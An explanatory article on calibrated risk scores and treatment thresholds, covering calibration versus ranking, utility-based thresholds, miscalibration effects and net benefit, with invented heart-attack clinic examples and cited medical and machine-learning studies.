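# Calibrated scores and thresholds: using expected outcomes to decide whom or what to recommend

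## What are a score, a threshold and a calibrated prediction?

A threshold rule turns a prediction into a decision. A model estimates how likely a patient is to have a heart attack, an applicant to repay a loan or a viewer to click on an advertisement, and the hospital, bank or website acts on the cases where the estimate is high enough. This works well if the model ranks likelier cases above less likely ones and if its estimates match how often the outcome happens, so that cases given an estimate of 30% have the outcome 30% of the time. People easily confuse these two properties. Statisticians call the second one calibration, and it matters most when the threshold is a specific level of risk, as in the rule "treat anyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least one in five".

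A *candidate* is a person or item being considered for selection. The candidate's *features*, written X, are the information available to the model. The *outcome*, Y, is what happens later. It may be 1 if a patient has a heart attack and 0 if not, or a quantity such as the money a customer spends. The model computes a number, the *score* S, from X. The system recommends *treatment*, which may be a drug, an offer or a display slot, whenever S is at least the *threshold* t.

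A score does not have to be a prediction. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor could apply a threshold rule by treating everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes. But an index of 30 does not mean that 30% of people with that index develop diabetes. To learn the actual rate, the doctor would have to count how many of them do.

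### The lookup table

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients and a drug that helps prevent heart attacks. The clinic records two features of each patient, smoking and blood pressure. Suppose it also knows how many patients with each combination of these features would have a heart attack within ten years if none were treated. The figures here are invented.

| Features X | Patients | Heart attacks | Average outcome E[Y\|X] |
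|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, normal blood pressure | 400 | 16 | 0.04 |
| Non-smoker, high blood pressure | 300 | 54 | 0.18 |
| Smoker, normal blood pressure | 200 | 44 | 0.22 |
| Smoker, high blood pressure | 100 | 46 | 0.46 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 160 | 0.16 |

The last column is the *conditional expectation*, E[Y|X]: the average outcome among all candidates with the same features. Barocas and colleagues call it a "statistical lookup table", which is a fair description of how one would use it. Where the outcome is yes or no, as here, the average is simply a frequency, and another name for it is the *response probability*. With a threshold of 0.20 the clinic treats the 300 smokers, 90 of whom would otherwise have had a heart attack, and leaves the 700 non-smokers alone. (Why 0.20 and not 0.10 depends on the costs of treating and of failing to treat.)

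E[Y|X] is the best possible predictor only in the sense that no other score computed from these two features has a smaller average squared error. If the clinic also measured cholesterol, the table would have eight rows, and a smoker who now scores 0.22 might score 0.35 or 0.12 instead. The 0.22 would still be the correct average for the broader group.

Outside toy examples, nobody has the whole table. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion rows, nearly all of them empty in any real dataset. The clinic also never observes a probability, only whether each patient has a heart attack. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of recent theory, starts from this difficulty. Because the data contain only outcomes, we cannot check a model against E[Y|X] directly, so we need another standard of correctness that we can check using outcomes.

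### What calibration asks for

Calibration is such a standard. A score S is calibrated if E[Y|S] = S, which means that the outcome Y happens for 30% of the candidates with a score of 0.3, and likewise for every other score. This condition groups candidates by their score, whereas the lookup table groups them by their features, and most confusion about calibration comes from missing that difference.

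The idea of calibration developed in weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be well calibrated. He thought this awkward for the theory of consistent belief, since real forecasters often are not well calibrated.

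The best predictor is calibrated, because everyone in the clinic with a score of 0.22 comes from a row of the table where the heart attack rate is 0.22. Many other scores are calibrated too. Suppose the clinic loses its smoking records and scores patients by blood pressure alone. Of the 600 patients with normal pressure, 60 have a heart attack, so they get a score of 0.10. Of the 400 with high pressure, 100 do, so they get 0.25. This score is also calibrated. With the threshold still at 0.20, the clinic now treats the 400 patients with high pressure. They include 300 non-smokers whose rate in the full table is 0.18, while the clinic leaves out 200 smokers with normal pressure whose rate is 0.22.

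What has happened is averaging. For any calibrated score computed from X,

S = E[ E[Y|X] | S ],

which is to say that the score equals the average of the best predictor over everyone who shares that score. The 0.25 in the example is an average of 300 people at 0.18 and 100 people at 0.46, and not one patient in the clinic belongs to a row at 0.25. For this reason Barocas and colleagues warn against reading a calibrated score as an individual's own probability.

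However, a coarser score leads to worse decisions only when it averages together candidates from both sides of the threshold. If the clinic had lost the blood pressure readings but kept the smoking records, smokers would score 0.30 and non-smokers 0.10. These scores would also be perfectly calibrated, and the threshold would select the same 300 patients as the full table does.

In *Calibration*, the medical statisticians Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) define four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average score match the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that the scores, on the whole, be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Moderate calibration is the definition above, E[Y|S] = S. Strong calibration requires the score to match the event rate for every combination of features, so the score must equal E[Y|X], a goal they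 call "utopic". When a study describes a model as well calibrated, it means moderate calibration at most, and sometimes only mean calibration.

### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give different numbers for the same case. The smoker with normal blood pressure gets 0.22 from the full table and 0.10 from the blood pressure score, and both scores are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu use the example of rain, where one calibrated forecaster may put the chance for tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%. The two are averaging over different sets of days. The first might group tomorrow with other days of falling air pressure and the second with other days in September, and it can rain on 60% of the days in the first set and 30% in the second.

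At a threshold of t = 0.5, two calibrated forecasts can disagree about whether to recommend an umbrella. Such disagreement can be informative. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes two calibrated experts who only ever announce 1/4 or 3/4, but whose announcements together show for certain whether it will rain. This happens if both say 3/4 on nine days in sixteen, both say 1/4 on one day, they differ on the other six (three each way), and it rains exactly when they agree. When the first expert says 1/4, the second agrees on one day in four, so it rains a quarter of the time. When the first says 3/4, the second agrees on three days in four, so it rains three quarters of the time. The same holds with the experts swapped, so both are calibrated.

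The forecaster at the far end of this scale gives every case the same number. If the clinic gives all 1,000 patients a score of 0.16, then 16% of the patients with that score have a heart attack, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But it can't help the clinic choose whom to treat, because the clinic would treat nobody with a threshold of 0.20 and everybody with a threshold of 0.10. Dawid had already noticed that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain would pass a calibration test, and DeGroot calls such a person the useless forecaster.

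Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run no matter what the weather does. Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that a good calibration record is no evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can achieve it while ignoring everything known about the weather. They don't dismiss calibration, which makes forecasts usable even though it doesn't make them informative.

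### Ranking well is a separate ability

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking candidates correctly but giving them the wrong scores. If every score in the clinic's full table were doubled, to 0.08, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.92, the patients would stay in the same order. But at a threshold of 0.20, the clinic would treat 600 people instead of the 300 it would treat using the correct scores, because the score for non-smokers with high blood pressure would rise from 0.18 to 0.36.

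Medical writers call the ability to rank candidates *discrimination*, in the sense of telling cases apart. The usual measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen candidate who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen candidate who does not. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all does not change it, and it cannot show whether they are calibrated.

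Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two British calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were practically equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and Framingham 206. A health service that chose the calculator with the higher AUC would therefore have selected nearly twice as many men. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that studies report discrimination, which AUC measures, more often than calibration.

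A single formula combines two abilities, separating cases with different outcomes and giving each group the right probability. Foster and Hart illustrate them with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. A third says 75% before the wet days and 25% before the dry ones. The first two are calibrated and the third is not, but the third knows more than the second. Each forecaster in effect sorts days into bins and labels each bin with a chance of rain. The third separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly but mislabels both bins, while the second puts every day in one bin and labels it correctly.

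The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, splits along the same line:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement.

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between a bin's label and the outcome rate inside it, and refinement is the average variance of outcomes within the bins. Lower is better for both. The forecaster who says 50% has a calibration error of zero and a refinement of 1/4. The forecaster who says 75% or 25% has a calibration error of 1/16 and a refinement of zero, which gives a lower total. Splitting the total this way dates from the 1960s and 1970s. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the split holds for every "proper" penalty, not just squared error. A penalty is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability.

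For the clinic's four scores it comes out as follows.

| Score | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | AUC | Treated at t = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, E[Y\|X] | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.74 | 300 |
| Blood pressure only | 0 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.63 | 400 |
| Constant 0.16 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full table, doubled | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.160 | 0.74 | 600 |

The doubled table has a worse Brier score than the constant, even though it ranks patients as well as any score could. The Brier score somewhat understates the table's value, because halving its numbers recovers the best predictor. No similar correction can fix the constant, which doesn't distinguish one patient from another. Someone who only needs to find the 100 patients at highest risk could use the doubled table as it is, but someone applying a threshold of 0.20 would need to halve its numbers first.

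One calibrated expert is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first expert's forecasts could imitate the second's. DeGroot shows that a person who can hear only one of them should then prefer the first, whatever the decision. The full table is at least as refined as the blood pressure score, and every calibrated score is at least as refined as the constant score. Many pairs of experts can't be compared in this way, and then the better choice can depend on the threshold.

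### "Calibrated recommendations"

Research on recommender systems uses "calibrated" in a different sense. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, calls a list of suggestions calibrated if its mix of genres matches the viewer's history. For a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list is about 70% romance and 30% action. Steck took the name by analogy with calibrated classifiers. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey, count 53 papers on the idea. Most use methods that reorder a finished list so that its mix matches the viewer's history.

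Calibration in this sense is a property of a list, and it doesn't require the predicted probability for any one film to be right. A system can also have calibrated scores and produce an uncalibrated list. In Steck's example, the tenth most likely romance is still more likely to be the viewer's choice than the most likely action film, so a system that ranks by exactly correct probabilities will suggest ten romances and no action films. A threshold on an expected outcome needs only calibration in the forecasters' sense, E[Y|S] = S.

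## Why does a threshold on an expected outcome have a meaning?

The clinic in the example treats anyone with a risk of at least 20%. Whether 20% is the right threshold depends on how much the drug helps a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack, and how much it harms one who would not. Once the clinic has put numbers on the benefit and the harm, it can use algebra to calculate the threshold.

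### From four utilities to one threshold

Call a candidate who will have the outcome if left untreated a *case*. The system can treat or not, and the candidate can be a case or not, so there are four possible results. Each has a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it is. Let U_TP be the utility of treating a case (a true positive), U_FN of failing to treat one (a false negative), U_FP of treating a non-case (a false positive) and U_TN of leaving a non-case alone (a true negative). For a candidate with response probability p, the expected utilities are

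treat: p·U_TP + (1 − p)·U_FP

don't treat: p·U_FN + (1 − p)·U_TN.

Treating is at least as good as not treating when

p·(U_TP − U_FN) ≥ (1 − p)·(U_TN − U_FP).

The bracket on the left is the gain from treating a case, G. The bracket on the right is the loss from treating a non-case, L. The threshold t is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

(1 − t)/t = G/L, or t = L/(G + L).

Both G and L must be positive. If treatment did not harm non-cases, for instance, the right decision would be to treat everyone, and a score would be unnecessary.

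Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the model's assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide while still unsure of the diagnosis.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) uses an example from Gail and Pfeiffer (2005) about detecting colorectal cancer. The treatment is an examination that can perforate the colon or make it bleed.

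| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | −11 | −1 |
| Don't examine | −100 | 0 |

The −1 stands for the risk of injury. The −11 combines that risk with the remaining chance of death or illness from a cancer caught early, and the −100 is for a missed cancer. So G = −11 − (−100) = 89 and L = 0 − (−1) = 1, which gives (1 − t)/t = 89 and t = 1/90, or about 1.1%. For a patient at 2% risk, the expected utility is −1.2 with the examination and −2 without it, so the patient should have it despite a 98% chance of having no cancer. If the injuries were twice as bad, −1 would become −2 and −11 would become −12, and the threshold would double to 2/90.

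In the heart attack clinic, a threshold of 0.20 means that the benefit of treating a case is four times the harm of treating a non-case. A threshold of 0.10 would mean it is nine times the harm. Suppose the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and its side effects are as bad for each patient as one-twentieth of a heart attack. Then the net benefit of treating a case is G = 1/4 − 1/20 = 1/5, and the harm of treating a non-case is L = 1/20. The ratio is 4, so the threshold is 0.20. Dividing the harm by the share of heart attacks prevented, 0.05/0.25, gives the same answer more quickly. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives that formula for treatments meant to prevent the same event that defines the disease. The formula assumes that the drug prevents the same share of heart attacks at every level of risk.

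A threshold implies a ratio of gain to loss, so people who disagree about the threshold also disagree about the ratio. Doctors offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, but they don't agree on how high the risk must be. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports that cutoffs of 1.66%, 2% and 3% are in use. By the formula, these imply that the gain from treating a woman who would develop cancer is about 59, 49 and 32 times the loss from treating one who wouldn't, respectively. A patient who dreads the side effects could reasonably choose a threshold above 3%.

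Machine learning researchers usually cite *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) for the same result. Elkan observed that a table of four costs has only one degree of freedom for decisions, since every table with the same ratio G/L leads to the same threshold. He also showed how easily people get such tables wrong. The table supplied with a well-known set of German credit data has a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two results. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the customer was, so the two refusals should have equal costs. The table counts a missed profit as a cost without counting an earned profit as a gain. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, because only the differences between lending and refusing enter the formula. With either version, the bank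 should lend when the chance of repayment is at least 5/6. But the bank gets the wrong total if it uses the mistaken table to add up what its decisions have earned.

When G and L are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Anyone who judges a model by its accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right, therefore assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

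### The best rule for the features and the best rule for the score

The algebra so far treats p as known. In practice, the clinic has either the full lookup table, E[Y|X], or a cruder score, and a different claim holds for each.

For a candidate with features X, treating instead of not treating changes the expected utility by

G·E[Y|X] − L·(1 − E[Y|X]) = (G + L)·(E[Y|X] − t).

The value of any rule based on the features is the sum of this quantity over the candidates the rule treats. The sum is largest when the rule treats every candidate for whom the quantity is positive and no candidate for whom it is negative. The rule "treat when E[Y|X] is at least t" does this, so no other rule that uses the same features can do better.

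Now suppose the clinic sees only a score S. It can't tell apart two patients who share a score, so it can only ask whether treating people with that score does good on average. The average change in utility is

(G + L)·(E[Y|S] − t),

and if S is calibrated, E[Y|S] = S, so the best rule is to treat when S is at least t. The threshold is the same as before, however crude the score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a more general version. Whether or not a score is calibrated, the best rule that uses only the score is to replace each value with the outcome rate at that value and then apply t.

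Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9, so the threshold for carrying one is a 10% chance of rain. That threshold is right for the best possible forecast, and also for any calibrated forecast if the decision-maker has no other information. Calibration also lets the decision-maker work out in advance how well the rule will do. A clinic that treats 400 patients with a calibrated score of 0.25 can expect 100 cases among them.

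A calibrated score is not necessarily as good as the full table. Suppose L = 1 and G = 4, so that t = 0.20, and utility is measured relative to treating nobody.

| Score | Treated | Cases treated | Non-cases treated | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, E[Y\|X] | 300 | 90 | 210 | 150 |
| Smoking only | 300 | 90 | 210 | 150 |
| Blood pressure only | 400 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Constant 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

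All four scores are calibrated, and in each row the clinic does as well as it can with that score. With the blood pressure score, it gets 50 units less than with the full table. It loses 30 of these by treating the 300 non-smokers whose actual rate is 0.18, and 20 by leaving out the 200 smokers whose actual rate is 0.22. The clinic needs the smoking records back to recover the 50 units, since no choice of threshold can do so.

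Perez-Lebel and colleagues give limits on this shortfall for a clinic that doesn't have the full table. They start from the *grouping loss*, which is the variance of E[Y|X] among candidates who share a score. If V is that variance and s the calibrated score, the shortfall per candidate is at most

½(G + L)·(√(V + (s − t)²) − |s − t|).

For a given variance, this is largest when s = t, so a mixture of high-risk and low-risk patients can do the most damage when their average risk is at the threshold, and much less when it is far away. For the blood pressure score, the formula gives at most 81 units for the patients at 0.25 and 47 for those at 0.10. The total is 128, while the true shortfall is 50. The lower limit is zero for both groups, so in this example the two limits together show little more than that the score might cause a shortfall.

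They had more success on real data. They applied six existing language models to 14 sets of posts labelled for hate speech and estimated the shortfall that would remain after recalibration. The estimate accounted for about half of the variation in how much decisions improved with further training, beyond the improvement from recalibration. The Brier score, the AUC and the usual measures of calibration error each accounted for a tenth or less.

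### When the outcome is an amount

Some outcomes are quantities, such as the money a person gives to charity after receiving a letter. If the letter costs c and brings in Y, the charity gains Y − c by sending it, and the expected gain is E[Y|X] − c. So the charity should send the letter when the expected donation is at least c. The same argument for a calibrated score applies here, with the score in dollars instead of a probability.

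In this setting a threshold on the chance of a response would be a mistake. Suppose a letter costs $1, one group of people has a 10% chance of giving $8, and another has a 2% chance of giving $100. The expected donations per letter are $0.80 and $2.00, so the charity should write only to the second group, even though it is less likely to respond. The charity therefore needs to estimate the amount as well as the probability. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001) makes this point and announces Elkan's work with Zadrozny on estimating both.

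Costs can also depend on the amount involved, and then each candidate has a different threshold. Elkan's paper on cost-sensitive learning gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is not. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is at least 23%. For $1,000 the threshold is 3.8%, so the bank should refuse a payment that has a 95% chance of being legitimate. The fraud score must therefore be calibrated among payments of each size. If it is right on average but too low for large payments, the bank will approve some large payments it should refuse, which is where it can lose the most money.

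The rule for amounts needs an assumption that the yes-or-no case doesn't. When Y can only be 0 or 1, the utilities of the two outcomes always lie on a straight line, so the average of Y is all we need to know about the outcome to decide. When Y can take many values, the average is enough only if utility is *linear* in Y, meaning that each extra dollar or year of life is worth as much as the last. A charity sending thousands of letters can safely assume this, but a patient considering one operation may not be able to.

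Doubilet and McNeil (1982), in *Treatment choice in gastric carcinoma*, calculated that surgery for stomach cancer without known spread increases life expectancy for average men and women up to age 80. They concluded that surgery is right for risk-neutral and risk-seeking patients. They did not extend this conclusion to risk-averse patients, because the operation is dangerous and its benefit comes later. As an invented example, suppose that one patient in five dies in surgery and the others live ten years, while every patient who refuses lives seven. Surgery has the higher average, at eight years. But someone who values a span of life at the square root of its length would refuse, since 0.8 × √10 is 2.53 and √7 is 2.65. For this patient the model would have to predict the expected utility of the years lived, E[u(Y)|X], because two treatments with the same average can carry very different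 risks.

### Scores without a unit

None of this applies to scores, such as body mass index, that aren't expected outcomes. If a reviewer rates applicants from 1 to 10, we can't substitute 7 for t in (1 − t)/t. A rank also depends on who else is in the pool. The highest-risk patient in a ward of non-smokers can have a lower risk than many lower-ranked patients in a ward of smokers.

Raw model outputs often look like probabilities when they are not. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class. They usually aren't, so the method counts the same evidence several times and produces numbers too close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank candidates correctly. He advised finding by experiment the cutoff on the raw output that corresponds to a true probability of t.

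That approach is still in use. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies it to emergency triage, where a language model gives a probability for each patient. For each assumption about how many times worse one kind of error is than the other, the researchers set each model's cutoff to minimize the total harm from errors on cases experts have reviewed. A model whose probabilities are consistently too low gets a lower cutoff. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a routine that searches for such a cutoff.

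Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that if the outcome rate never falls as the score rises, moving the cutoff and recalibrating the score lead to identical decisions. They also point out that neither takes less work, because finding the right cutoff requires learning the outcome rate it corresponds to. A calibrated score requires this work only once. If side effects are worse than expected, the clinic can raise its threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 the same day, whereas a clinic with ratings from 1 to 10 would have to go back to its outcome data.

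### When ranking is enough

Sometimes the threshold doesn't matter. If a hospital has ten intensive care beds and far more than ten patients who would benefit, it should give the beds to the ten with the highest E[Y|X], assuming the gain G and the loss L are the same for everyone. Any score that ranks patients in the same order will pick the same ten. This is called *top-k selection*, where k is the number of places.

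Choosing the k highest-ranked candidates works only if more than k candidates stand to benefit, a condition that Flores and colleagues state and people tend to forget. Suppose the heart attack clinic has a budget for 500 courses of the drug and gives them to the 500 patients at highest risk. After the 300 smokers, it would treat 200 non-smokers whose risk is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.20, and lose 20 units of utility. With a budget for 100 courses, a ranking would be enough because all of them would go to smokers, but the clinic can't tell from a ranking alone which of these situations it is in.

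Even with a fixed number of places, ranking candidates correctly by probability can also lead to the wrong choice if they differ in value. Suppose a website has one display slot and two advertisements. The first has a 2% chance of a click and pays $1 per click, and the second has a 1% chance and pays $3. The second is worth more, with an expected payment of 3 cents per display against 2 cents for the first. Now suppose the model outputs the square of each probability, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The advertisements are still in the right order by chance of a click, but multiplying by the payments gives 0.0004 and 0.0003, so the website shows the first. Similarly, if a hospital merges two lists of patients whose scores are on different scales, the merged list can be in the wrong order even if each original list was in the right order.

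The AUC measures ranking, and Flores and colleagues explain why it is a poor guide when no one has fixed the number of places. They cite a result by Hand (2009) that, for calibrated scores, the AUC amounts to an average of the loss from wrong decisions over many thresholds, using the model's own scores as the thresholds. Comparing the AUCs of two models with different spreads of scores therefore applies different assumptions about how bad each error is, and no doctor or judge chose those assumptions. Flores and colleagues also say that most real systems make independent decisions under uncertain thresholds. Their survey can't confirm that, because it counted the measures that papers report, not how people use the models.

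### Which training losses produce an expectation

Training adjusts a model's scores to reduce a *loss*, a penalty for the gap between score and outcome. The loss determines whether the scores approach the conditional expectation or some other quantity.

With squared loss, the expected penalty for giving the score s to candidates with features X is

E[(Y − s)² | X] = Var(Y|X) + (E[Y|X] − s)².

The variance doesn't depend on s, so the penalty is smallest at s = E[Y|X]. This holds for amounts as well as yes-or-no outcomes. With logarithmic loss, the penalty is −log s if the outcome happens and −log(1 − s) if it doesn't, so the average penalty is −p·log s − (1 − p)·log(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), so s = p.

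Absolute loss, |Y − s|, looks just as natural. But for a yes-or-no outcome its expected value is

p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·s = p + s·(1 − 2p),

which is a straight line in s. It is lowest at s = 0 whenever p is below one half, and at s = 1 whenever p is above. Every row of the clinic's table has a rate below one half, so a model that minimised absolute loss would give all 1,000 patients a score of 0, and the clinic would treat none of them. In general, absolute loss leads to the *median*, the value with half of the outcomes on either side. The median donation from a group in which 2% of people give $100 is zero, and a charity that relied on it would never write to them.

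The right loss doesn't guarantee the right scores. A model may be too simple to represent E[Y|X], and then, as Gopalan and Hu note, minimising the loss finds only the closest approximation that the model allows. Changing the proportion of cases in the training data can also change what the scores estimate. To get the effect of a threshold of t = 0.20 from software that always uses 0.5, people often keep only a quarter of the non-cases, since t/(1 − t) = 1/4. In the clinic this leaves 44 cases and 39 non-cases among smokers with normal blood pressure. Their score rises from 0.22 to 0.53, just above 0.5, while non-smokers with high blood pressure score 0.47, just below it. The decisions are correct, but the smokers' risk is still 0.22. Elkan advised against this, in part because it has little effect on several standard learning methods. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying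 the threshold afterwards.

Squared and logarithmic loss are also averages over thresholds. If treating a non-case carries a penalty of t and missing a case a penalty of 1 − t, where t is the threshold, then the average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the squared loss. Logarithmic loss is a similar average with extra weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other. Training with either loss therefore fits a score for every threshold at once, which is more than some users need. Flores and colleagues compared two versions of a breast cancer model, one of them tuned around a threshold of 2%. The tuned version had a much worse Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but its average penalty for wrong decisions was about 18% lower over the range from 1.66% to 3%, where doctors disagree about tamoxifen.

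## What happens to decisions when the score is miscalibrated?

A miscalibrated score does harm only when it changes a decision. If the heart attack clinic doubles every score in its full table and keeps the threshold at 0.20, the error is largest for smokers with high blood pressure, but the clinic already treated them and still does. The decision changes only for the 300 non-smokers with high blood pressure, whom the clinic now treats because their doubled scores are over the threshold.

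Even then, the loss on each of these non-smokers depends only on how far their true rate of 0.18 is from the threshold, not on the size of the error. The clinic loses the same 30 units of utility in total whether their score is 0.21, 0.36 or 0.99.

A small error in the score can change the decision only for candidates near the threshold, where a wrong decision does little harm. A very harmful decision requires a large error. The total harm depends on how many candidates there are at each level of risk. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that errors matter most for risks close to the treatment threshold.

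A miscalibrated score can change treatment decisions for many people. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2008) compared the QRISK2 calculator with a modified version of the older, American Framingham score. Framingham put 112,156 patients at a ten-year risk of 20% or more, the threshold for treatment. QRISK2 put 46,094 of those patients below 20%, and the observed ten-year risk in that group was 16.6%. Doctors who relied on Framingham would have treated this group even though its observed risk was below the threshold.

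### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted to measure the consequences of using a model without collecting anything beyond the data used to test it. Their measure, *net benefit*, counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives. With n candidates and a threshold of t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) equals L/G, the harm of treating a non-case divided by the gain from treating a case. At t = 0.20, the weight is one quarter. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, illustrate this threshold with a doctor who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer.

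With its correct scores, the clinic treats 90 cases and 210 non-cases among 1,000 patients, so its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.210/4 = 0.0375. This is as good as treating 37.5 cases and no non-cases per 1,000 patients. It also equals the earlier utility of 150 divided by the 1,000 patients and by the gain, G = 4.

A model should be compared with two policies that need no model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody has a net benefit of (π − t)/(1 − t), where π is the overall outcome rate and t is the threshold, so it is better than treating nobody when t is below π and worse when t is above it. A *decision curve* plots the net benefit of the model and these two policies over a range of thresholds. Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful at any threshold where one of the two policies has a higher net benefit, because patients would then be better off if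 the doctor ignored the model.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites net benefit in a form that makes these comparisons easy to read. Let s be the share of candidates the model selects for treatment and r the outcome rate among them. Then TP/n = s·r and FP/n = s·(1 − r), so

net benefit = s·[r − (1 − r)·t/(1 − t)] = s/(1 − t) · (r − t).

The first factor is positive whenever the model selects anyone, so using the model does better than treating nobody exactly when the outcome rate among the people it selects is above the threshold.

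The same formula gives the comparison with treating everybody, which means also treating the remaining share, 1 − s. This adds (1 − s)/(1 − t) · (r₀ − t) to the net benefit, where r₀ is the outcome rate among those remaining candidates. So the model beats treating everybody exactly when the outcome rate among the candidates it leaves out is below the threshold. Anyone with outcome data can check both conditions by counting cases on each side of the threshold.

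### When a model is worse than no model

Suppose a model overpredicts, so that every score is at least as high as the true rate. The candidates it leaves out have scores below the threshold t, so their true rates are also below t, and the model always beats treating everybody. But some of the candidates it selects also have true rates below t. If there are enough of them, the rate in the whole selected group falls below t, and treating nobody would be better than using the model.

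When a model underpredicts, everyone it selects has a true rate of at least the threshold t, so using it can't be worse than treating nobody. But it may leave out many candidates whose true rate is above t, and then using it can be worse than treating everybody.

The overall outcome rate π limits the thresholds at which overprediction and underprediction can each cause harm. If a model ranks candidates better than chance, the people it selects have an outcome rate above π, so their rate can be below the threshold t only if π is also below t. Overprediction can therefore make such a model harmful only at thresholds above π and, by the same argument, underprediction can make it harmful only at thresholds below π.

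The clinic's overall rate is 0.16. The table compares the clinic's correct scores with two sets of wrong ones and gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Scores | Treated | Outcome rate among treated | Net benefit | Net benefit of treating everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Correct | 300 | 0.30 | 37.5 | −50 |
| 0.20 | Doubled | 600 | 0.24 | 30 | −50 |
| 0.40 | Correct | 100 | 0.46 | 10 | −400 |
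| 0.40 | Doubled | 300 | 0.30 | −50 | −400 |
| 0.10 | Correct | 600 | 0.24 | 93.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.10 | Divided by three | 100 | 0.46 | 40 | 66.7 |

At a threshold of 0.20, doubling the scores reduces the net benefit by a fifth, but the model is still worth using. At 0.40, the doubled scores are harmful because the clinic treats 300 smokers whose outcome rate is 0.30, which is below the threshold. In the last row, 46% of the treated patients would have had a heart attack, so a doctor who looked only at them would think the model was working very well. But 114 of the 900 untreated patients have a heart attack, a rate of 12.7%, which is above the 10% threshold.

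### Simulated and real patients

Van Calster and Vickers tested the effect of miscalibration on simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They generated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.998. Then they distorted the scores without changing their order. To make a model overpredict or underpredict, they shifted the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount. In one setting, patients with a score of 20% had a true risk of about 8%. They also stretched the log-odds to make the scores too extreme, as happens when a model overfits its training data, or shrank them to make the scores too close to the average.

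Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Overprediction made some models harmful at thresholds above the event rate, and underprediction made some harmful at thresholds below it. Scores that were too extreme did harm at thresholds both above and below the event rate, because they are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. Scores too close to the average never made a model harmful. If such a model gives a patient a score above a high threshold, the patient's true risk is even higher.

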